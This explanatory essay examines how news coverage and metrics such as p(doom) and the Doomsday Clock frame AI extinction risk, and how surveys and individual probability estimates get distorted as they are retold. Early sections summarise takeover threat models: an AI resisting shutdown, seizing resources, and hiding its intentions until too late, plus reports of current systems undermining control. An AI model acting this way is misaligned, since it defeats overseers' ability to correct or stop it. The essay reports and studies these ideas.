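# How the media frame AI extinction risk, and how simple metrics such as p(doom) spread

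## The claim that AI could end humanity, and how news and numbers carry it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Since 2023 many more people have encountered the argument, mostly in headlines, columns and viral posts, and often with the risk given as a percentage. What they hear about the risk therefore depends on journalists' habits and how surveys calculate their figures, as well as on the argument itself.

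### The claim and the main reply

In its simplest form, the claim is about losing control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This includes cases where people passively hand over control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

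*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, traces the most common steps in the argument that AI could end humanity. In this argument, an AI becomes vastly more capable than people and pursues goals that do not match human welfare. Whatever its final goal, it adopts useful intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AI competes with humanity and displaces it. Some speakers add that a far more intelligent entity could predict and exploit people, who would have no way to contest it.

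The argument that AI could end humanity depends on two failures at once, one of alignment and one of control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, shows this in a two-by-two table, where the worst case is a misaligned superintelligence that nobody controls. If people lose control of a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with theirs, it still behaves well. If its goals are misaligned but people keep control, they can still restrain it.

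The main sceptical reply is that intelligence does not by itself produce motives. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. Worried researchers answer that nobody has to, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. They have some evidence. According to the Singapore document, today's systems already use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. The dispute depends partly on how much such behaviour reveals about far more capable machines, and partly on timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, which holds that people will have many chances to step in before any system becomes uncontrollable. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence might hide its intentions until it was too late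 to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because the harm could be so severe. It does not resolve the disagreement.

The people in this dispute fall into several overlapping camps. Some prominent AI researchers are worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, who announced his departure from Google in 2023. The rationalist community, which grew up around online forums devoted to clearer reasoning, has discussed the danger for years and tends to attach probabilities to beliefs. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have directed funds and careers towards preventing it. AI companies build the technology and also warn about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"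 in its September 2026 share prospectus.

On the other side, critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru question whether extinction risk deserves so much attention when AI is already doing harm. Many of them believe that attention to extinction lowers concern about AI's present harms, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. LeCun and others think the risk of extinction is negligible. A person can dismiss that risk and also care little about present harms, or worry about both, but these positions are hard to show in a story with two sides.

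### Four ideas from the study of news

A journalist with 800 words has to choose which parts of this to print. The standard account of that selection is Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. A full frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

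Suppose an AI company announces that its model resisted being shut down in a test. One newspaper runs a story about a machine escaping human control, blames a reckless race between laboratories and quotes people who want a pause. Another runs a story about a firm exaggerating its product's powers, blames marketing and quotes people who want rules on advertising. Every sentence in both stories could be accurate. Entman argues that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes, and a reader of either story would miss the other's explanation. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it.

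Wording alone can change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. 72 percent chose the safe option over a gamble when it was described as "200 people will be saved", but 22 percent did when it was described as "400 people will die". Similarly, a 5 percent chance of extinction is also a 95 percent chance of avoiding it, but few editors would lead with the second figure.

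Agenda-setting is the influence that the amount of media coverage has on which issues people think important. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues in the 1968 presidential election. They also coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' ranking of the issues was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

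That correlation does not prove that news coverage shapes which issues readers consider important, as McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote. It compares a handful of issues in one town at one time, and newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as well as lead them. A decade later, Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, found researchers still divided over which way the causation ran, and turned to experiments to settle it. For AI, the hypothesis predicts that a month of extinction stories would move AI up people's list of national problems, but not whether people would come to believe the stories.

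False balance is the practice of giving two sides equal room when expert opinion is not evenly divided. The classic study of it, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural fluctuation, and 35 percent mentioned both but stressed the human contribution, the position closest to the scientific consensus. Reporters misled their readers by following a professional norm of fairness.

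Boykoff and Boykoff applied the same test to articles about what governments should do, and counted 78 percent as balanced. The blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science shows with what ought to be done about it, and the objection also applies to AI. A critic needs a known distribution of expert opinion to show that balance is false. Climate science had one in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts disagree about AI extinction, so an article that presents two sides may be fair. But it would mislead readers if most experts put the risk in single-digit percentages and the reporter quoted only one person certain of doom and one who called the idea nonsense.

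The last of the four ideas, the availability cascade, describes how a belief spreads. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the psychological finding that people judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A cascade begins when someone voices a belief, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next person. It continues because people with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and because people who privately disagree keep quiet to protect their reputations. An AI researcher with no firm view might put the risk at 10 percent because colleagues do, while another who thinks it far smaller says nothing. In a sceptical department, the same motives would lower the estimates people state.

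Kuran and Sunstein's account of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, shows how a number can affect such a process. In 1989 an American environmental group extrapolated from unfinished animal tests and estimated that one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* covered the story, showing a skull and crossbones over an apple. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed and schools were taking them off the menu. The agency later estimated the risk at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's figure. Kuran and Sunstein note that some scientists still defended the alarm as well founded.

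A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that such campaigns often do good by alerting people to neglected problems. Popular accounts of the term tend to leave out this benefit. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the concept the most important idea he has met in 20 years, beneath an epigraph about politicians who frighten the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary". Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the same mental shortcut pushes some people towards action and others towards inaction, depending on whether they have relevant events to recall. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so the shortcut can also lead people to neglect that risk.

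### What a percentage means

Most of the figures in this dispute are personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. One example is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against a record, since it should rain on about 70 percent of the days to which they give a 70 percent chance of rain. There is no such record for human extinction. A figure of 10 percent may come from months of modelling or from a gut feeling, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

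Many of these numbers are also conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, a researcher might see a 40 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if someone does. Leaving aside disasters from lesser AI, the overall risk is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 percent. The researcher could honestly give either 25 or 10 percent when asked how likely doom is. A reporter who quotes the 25 percent without its condition makes the overall risk look two and a half times as high. Deadlines cause similar confusion, because the risk of catastrophe by 2035 is different from the risk of it ever happening.

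Groups of experts bring a further choice. Imagine that ten of them estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction, and answer, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 99

The median is the middle answer when all are ranked. With ten answers, it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5 here, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 191, divided by ten, which gives 19.1 percent, almost four times the median. Three headlines about the same ten people would all be true: "Typical expert puts extinction risk at 5 percent", "Experts put extinction risk at 19 percent on average", and "Four in ten experts put extinction risk at 1 percent or less".

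The gap between the mean and the median comes from the high answers. Without the expert who said 99, the mean falls to 10.2, while the median stays at 5. Real surveys of AI researchers have produced similarly lopsided answers. The median better describes a typical respondent, but the mean can be useful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, who may not want to ignore the few who think it likely. Neither figure shows how much these ten people disagree.

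### Why the number travels: the Doomsday Clock

The argument for extinction takes several steps, and a sceptic can object to any of them. But a percentage fits in a headline, and readers can compare it with last year's or someone else's without knowing how anyone arrived at it. Boykoff and Boykoff noticed a related bias in reporting, where equal time favours whoever has the view that is easier to grasp, because new and complex ideas take longer to explain. A number is very easy to grasp, and reporters can write a new story when it changes.

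The Doomsday Clock expressed the risk of catastrophe as a simple number long before p(doom). Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. For its first magazine cover, in 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight. Langsdorf wanted to convey urgency, but chose the position because "it suited my eye", as quoted in the Bulletin's *Martyl Langsdorf, designer of the Doomsday Clock*.

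The drawing became a gauge of danger in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. He decided every later movement until his death in 1973, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Today a board of 18 experts sets the time, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. In 1991, with the Cold War over, the *Bulletin* moved the hand back to 17 minutes, beyond the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. By then the Clock had appeared in songs by the Clash, the Who and Iron Maiden, and in the graphic novel *Watchmen*.

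The *Bulletin* does not claim that the Doomsday Clock measures anything. Its FAQ, which Transcend reposted, states that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and likens the board's work to a doctor's diagnosis. Readers still take it for a measurement. Scientific American's opinion post *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes the Clock's "faux precision" because one dial covers both nuclear war, which could unfold in hours, and the melting of an ice sheet, which takes a century or more. The post argues that the Clock really gauges how worried the board is. John Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor, conceded to the post's author that he understood the tendency to treat the Clock as "some kind of metric, an actual calculation". The post also observes that every tick makes headlines around the world, while hardly anyone reads the magazine.

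On 27 January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) listed "threats from AI, climate change and nuclear war", with AI first. The AI passages in the Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) cover disinformation, AI-designed pathogens and the use of AI in nuclear command. They leave out superintelligence escaping human control, which a reader of the headline might picture.

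The Swiss business school IMD (2026) runs an AI Safety Clock for the danger of uncontrolled AI. In March 2026 it moved the clock two minutes forward, to 18 minutes before midnight. This clock and the Doomsday Clock have no unit in common, so although the AI Safety Clock is set nearly thirteen times as far from midnight, that doesn't mean uncontrolled AI is a more distant danger.

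## P(doom): how a forum shorthand became a news metric

A p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of doom. The notation comes from probability theory, in which P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. Anyone can give a p(doom), whereas a board of experts sets the Doomsday Clock. People who give one usually don't say what they mean by doom.

### From LessWrong to the New York Times

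The earliest known use of the term is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. In a 2010 comment, he advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" against consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money. He meant the research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he thought had an incentive to exaggerate. Other users voted the 2010 comment down to minus four.

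A LessWrong reader who later searched for the expression found no further use until late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published dialogue. By then people may have been saying it aloud for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, dislikes the term, though some assume it came from him. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he recalls spending two decades telling people at parties to stop trading "insane made-up" guesses about when advanced AI will arrive. Just as they seemed to be listening, he writes, people invented p(doom) to trade instead.

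The press picked up the term in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. On 7 July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. A week later, Australia's ABC News published an explainer about a dark in-joke that had turned serious. On 6 December the New York Times ran a column by its technology writer Kevin Roose headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

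Other outlets followed within a day. Business Insider quoted Roose's column and joked that his sources might have been asking for the "pee room". It explained p(doom) as a score out of 100 and said that a score of around 80 made someone a "doomer". Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) used the same scale.

P(doom) then spread well beyond technology news. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard launched a label called p(doom) Records. The podcaster Liron Shapira made "What's your p(doom)?" a regular segment of his show, *Doom Debates*. An investment strategist told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50. USC's *What's your p(doom)?* (2025) describes an assignment at the university's engineering school in which students calculate and defend a figure.

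Journalists and interviewers now give their own numbers too. Roose has given 5 to 15 percent, and Casey Newton, another technology journalist, has given 5 percent. The podcast host Lex Fridman volunteered 10 percent while interviewing Google's chief executive in June 2025. A reporter who publishes a p(doom) accepts that the question has a sensible numerical answer, which is disputed, though readers may well want to know what the reporter believes.

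### What the listed numbers measure

Wikipedia keeps a running table of named people's p(doom). In autumn 2026 it had 39 entries, from Marc Andreessen at 0 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose range goes up to 99.999999 percent. The table includes two Nobel laureates, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a political livestreamer.

Some academic authors use the table as a source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents its figures as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligence. Wikipedia's own definition is wider. It covers any "existentially catastrophic" outcome, and the article warns that the outcomes differ from one prediction to the next. The notes attached to the entries show how much they differ:

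| Person | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction within a decade of 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | over 50% | His own view of the risk |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | His view after weighing what others think |
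| Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner | 20% | A catastrophic outcome, including one in which people turn AI against humanity |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | An irreversibly damaged future within ten years of building powerful AI |

Irving and Hubinger are answering different questions, so Irving isn't necessarily more worried, even though his figure is about five times Hubinger's. Suppose Irving also thought superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. His estimate of the risk of doom from superintelligence by that date would then be at most 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10 percent, and his estimate for extinction would be lower still. His answer to Hubinger's question could therefore be lower than Hubinger's own. Hubinger's figure leaves out anything that might happen after 2036.

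Writers cite two different figures for Hinton's p(doom). *The three main doctrines* lists him at 50 percent, as does *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20 percent. The lower figure already includes other people's opinions, so it is a reasonable guide to his final judgment but the wrong one to average with other experts' estimates, because the average would count those opinions twice. When a crowd guesses the number of beans in a jar, the errors tend to cancel out only if people guess before seeing each other's answers. AI researchers have been reading each other's p(doom)s for years, so close agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looked. The same problem arises in what Kuran and Sunstein call availability cascades, where people form beliefs partly from what others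 say.

A few entries are hardly estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, appears at 10–90 percent, but he was describing how unsure people ought to be. In the post behind that entry, he discussed a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of an AI takeover fell outside that range. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, appears at 5–50 percent. His entry is dated May 2025, when someone looked up the post, but the figure comes from a question-and-answer post of 2011.

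The event a figure refers to can also change as writers repeat it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. He was counting harm done by people, organizations and states as well as failures of the AI itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported this as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI "could destroy humanity". A catastrophe for civilization could leave most people alive, so Axios had turned a broad estimate into a narrower and more frightening one. The range also changed in a conversation described in Nicole Levin's *The doom scale*, where a guest at a San Francisco house party put Amodei "between 10-50".

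Writers also define the term differently. USC's assignment counts social, environmental, political or economic collapse as doom. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines p(doom) as how strongly someone believes that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades, and calls the notation "pseudo-scientific". A student who expects AI to cause a severe economic depression and a columnist who expects no extinction could therefore give very different numbers even if they agree about what will happen.

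### Paul Christiano's "50% chance"

Paul Christiano once led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. In late April 2023 he discussed the risk on the *Bankless* podcast and quoted a few numbers. Some listeners misinterpreted them, so on 27 April he published a breakdown to clear up the confusion. It gave three main figures:

- 22 percent for an AI takeover
- 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
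- 46 percent for humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years

These outcomes overlap. Christiano put the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11 percent, and the chance that they die in some other way, such as a more destructive war, at 9 percent. Adding that 9 percent to the 22 percent for takeover gives a 31 percent chance of takeover, mass death or both. The remaining 15 points, about a third of his total for a ruined future, cover other ways of ruining it during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

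He wrote that the numbers were good to only half a significant figure, and that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. The only one that had much to do with his job was the 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, which is part of the 22 percent. He didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that estimate. In a comment below the post, he added that it would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent a takeover.

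Six days later, on 3 May, the Independent published Anthony Cuthbertson's story *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023). The article reported that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity", and quoted him on a "50/50 chance of doom" once AI reaches and surpasses human ability. The headline omitted that condition. A reader who took "doom" to mean extinction would have come away with a probability more than twice the one Christiano had published for most people dying.

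Christiano had said both "doom" and "50/50" on the podcast, so Cuthbertson could fairly quote them. But Christiano's more careful figures had been online for almost a week, and other outlets also led with the biggest number. Business Insider ran the headline *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), while the text quoted him on a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* took its story from Business Insider and kept the 50 percent. Fortune (2023) instead wrote of a "non-zero chance" that AI could annihilate humanity, which was accurate but almost uninformative, since even sceptics rarely claim the risk is exactly zero.

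Wikipedia's table still lists Christiano at 50 percent and cites the Independent, although a note now gives his breakdown. His statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026 gave no percentage that could be added to the table. Axios quoted him as expecting that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". The 2023 headlines had left out that condition.

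### Splitting the number into steps

Christiano divided doom into outcomes. Growiec and Prettner divide it into the events that would have to happen along the way, and assign a probability to each:

- p1: AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer intervene.
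- p3: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p4: if its goals start out well aligned, they later go wrong and the AI cannot correct them.

Doom can then come about in two ways, through an AI that is misaligned from the beginning or through one that goes wrong later. The total is the sum of the two:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Two researchers might disagree only about p2, the chance of takeover. Both give a 90 percent chance that such AI arrives, a 30 percent chance that it is misaligned from the start, and a 50 percent chance that an aligned one later goes wrong and can't be corrected. One thinks people will probably keep the important decisions for themselves and puts p2 at 20 percent. The other expects companies and armies to hand decisions to AI because their rivals are doing so, and puts it at 90 percent.

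For the researcher who expects people to stay in charge, the sum is 0.054 + 0.063 = 0.117, or about 12 percent. For the other, it is 0.243 + 0.2835 = 0.5265, or about 53 percent. They agree on every question about how the machines will behave, and differ over what people will do under competitive pressure, a subject on which a machine learning expert has no special authority. In a news story, however, they would look like an optimist and a pessimist about AI.

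Matching totals can also hide disagreement. Someone who knows nothing and sets all four steps at 50 percent gets a total of 19 percent. Someone who is certain that such AI is coming, but puts takeover and initial misalignment at 30 percent each and later failure at 50 percent, gets 20 percent. If they are then asked how likely doom is once the AI exists, the first person's figure doubles to 37.5 percent, while the second person's stays at 20 percent.

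Growiec and Prettner match these two sets of numbers with Bengio's 20 percent and Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. They stress that the values for each step are their own illustrations, and that as far as they know nobody has asked the experts for theirs. The match with Amodei is loose because the formula covers only AI takeover, while his figure included what people might do with AI. The formula also treats every takeover by a misaligned AI as doom, whereas Christiano thought many people might survive one.

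Adding more steps does not necessarily improve an estimate. Liam Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, assigned probabilities to 11 claims, any one of which would avert doom if true. Together they implied a risk of about 37.5 percent. He thought this was far too high and lowered it to the figure in his title, then raised it to 17.42 percent in a later post. Long chains are very sensitive to small changes. If each of 11 steps towards doom has a 90 percent chance, the total is 31 percent, but at 80 percent each it is 9 percent. Few people can tell whether they are 80 or 90 percent sure of something that has never happened. Robins, who did not claim to have found the right answer, offered the exercise as a way to lay out his reasoning, and it works well for that because readers can see exactly which step to dispute.

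### Arguments over whether to use it at all

Some of the sharpest criticism of p(doom) comes from people who take the risk seriously. In January 2024 Isaac King, a writer in the rationalist community, urged anyone who wanted to reduce the risk to stop using the term. He pointed out that it might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within 200, or shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, and that he could list about ten other meanings. People who do not notice this end up debating different questions. King also thought the notation put off the public, most of whom have never studied probability, and made it easy for opponents to dismiss the subject as made-up numbers. He recommended plain warnings such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

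King had a point about plain language. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026, which also accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. But Axios says the story became far more explosive after Hubinger backed Coxon and gave his estimate of over 10 percent, so the number seems to have helped too.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that p(doom) leaves out what people do about the risk, so a figure can mislead. Suppose a researcher says 2 percent because he expects governments to step in with strict rules before AI becomes dangerous. A legislator who hears only "2 percent" may conclude that no rules are needed. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* questioned this too, asking whose policy he meant and how much remaining risk would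 count as prevention.

A deeper objection is that nobody can check these numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled his figure, the next year's records would have revealed the error. A 30 percent estimate of AI doom can't be tested this way, because humanity's survival would be consistent with it and extinction would leave nobody to check. The essay also asks readers to imagine cardiologists who study the same scans and estimate a patient's risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1 to 99 percent. Most patients would doubt the method before trying to pick the best doctor.

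Cosmos Institute accepts that forecasters can earn trust through a long record of similar predictions, but argues that a good record on elections and ceasefires is weak evidence of good judgment about an unprecedented event. It also isn't clear which events count as similar. AI extinction could be compared to new technologies that went wrong or to the extinction of species, and each comparison suggests a different starting probability.

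For these reasons, Cosmos Institute wants p(doom) kept out of policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide governments. Officials often compare dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do. Extinction would do so much harm that even a tiny, invented probability can make it outweigh every ordinary problem. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. They fund several approaches at once, start with cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for acting on harms they can observe.

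Growiec and Prettner reach the opposite conclusion about how much to spend, also without relying on a precise p(doom). They ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth, and decline to predict the risk itself. In their model, large spending on AI safety is justified even when the risk is low. This result holds under a wide range of assumptions, so a government that accepted the model would not have to decide whether the risk was 5 or 20 percent. It would still have to believe that the risk was more than negligible, which critics such as Yann LeCun reject.

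The best argument for asking people their p(doom) is that the answers reveal very large disagreements. Shapira concedes that debating whether the answer is 30 or 70 percent would be a waste of time. He asks because more than a third of his guests fall outside the range of 10 to 90 percent, or reject the idea of giving a number. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball on his show, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and Ball put his below 0.1 percent. Shapira thought this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. LeCun's figure is below 0.01 percent and the lower of Hinton's two estimates starts at 10 percent, a gap of at least a thousandfold. Different definitions of doom might account for a factor of two or five, but hardly for a factor of a thousand.

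Numbers also have an advantage over words. A climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call a risk "high" when one means serious damage and the other means that everyone probably dies. Comparing numbers can also reveal disagreements that a statement like "I'm quite worried about AI" would hide. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and that he saw at least a 9 percent chance of human extinction by 2050. A listener divided the second figure by the first and found that Buterin expected at least three quarters of doom outcomes to be extinction by 2050. Christiano's figures imply that fewer than half would involve even most people dying. Buterin's p(doom) is much lower than Christiano's 46 percent, but he expects doom to be deadlier if it comes.

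King's supporters answer that vague words at least sound vague, whereas "40 percent" sounds as if everyone knows what it refers to. That is a good reason to define the number, and researchers on several sides already agree on what the definition needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls p(doom) a "serious metric" but admits that there is no standard way to calculate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability can be informative when its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people deploy AI are clear. Unlike most entries in Wikipedia's table, Hubinger's statement met part of that standard by specifying human extinction and a ten-year limit.

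### A badge of membership?

Yudkowsky calls p(doom) "some sort of weird astrological sign", and King calls it a shibboleth, a word that identifies the members of a group. That would mean people give a number mainly to show where they belong. Levin's account of the house party supports this reading. A researcher there asked for her p(doom) as casually as if he were discussing weekend plans. His own was around 60, and another guest teased him for having just bought a Tesla. Levin said maybe 20, "if only because I'm naturally an optimistic person", but she doubted that anyone's number meant much.

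Using the term p(doom) does signal that someone has spent time around people who worry about AI, but the number they give is harder to dismiss as a badge of group identity. Such badges don't usually change, yet Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20 percent to over 80 in two years. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey in which experts with low figures tended to see AI as a tool that people can control, and those with high figures as an agent that they cannot. Members of rival groups might divide that way, but so would people who had thought about the question and disagreed. The evidence that the number is a badge consists mostly of anecdotes from the San Francisco Bay Area, and it applies better to guests who mention a figure at a party than to researchers who publish a breakdown of their estimates.

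The group's numbers do cause confusion among people outside it. Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Some researchers now refuse to give a figure. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his, he declined, saying that he had little confidence in his answer and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the figures seem more important than they are.

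## "Half of AI researchers": a survey result and its retellings

In the spring of 2023, a claim spread that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. It was harder to dismiss as personal opinion than one researcher's p(doom), because it seemed to represent the whole profession. The claim came from a survey that AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, had run in the summer of 2022. The survey did find something close to this, but the figure of exactly half came from 162 answers to a question that wasn't only about extinction.

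### How AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 her team wrote to 4,271 authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, answered at least part of the survey. The next year the team added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It offered $50 to everyone who took part, and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied.

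One question about extremely bad outcomes has stayed the same since 2016. Respondents have to assume that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

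Grace came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so in 2022 she added two questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in one and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other. In 2023 she added a third question, which was the first with a 100-year time limit. Each respondent saw only one of these questions, chosen at random.

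In 2022, 149 people answered the question about AI advances, and their median answer was 5 percent. The question about losing control had 162 respondents and a median of 10 percent. Exactly half of those respondents (81) gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

AI Impacts has been slow to publish the 2024 results. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. People had also been betting on the results in a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). Its creator extended the deadline in March 2026 because the results still weren't out, and they don't seem to have been published since. The latest published figures therefore show what researchers thought in October 2023, less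 than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### What each retelling dropped

The first account of the 2022 results was careful. In August 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and the next sentence added that another 25 percent put the chance at zero. Together the two figures show a divided field, but the slogan "half of AI researchers" used only the first.

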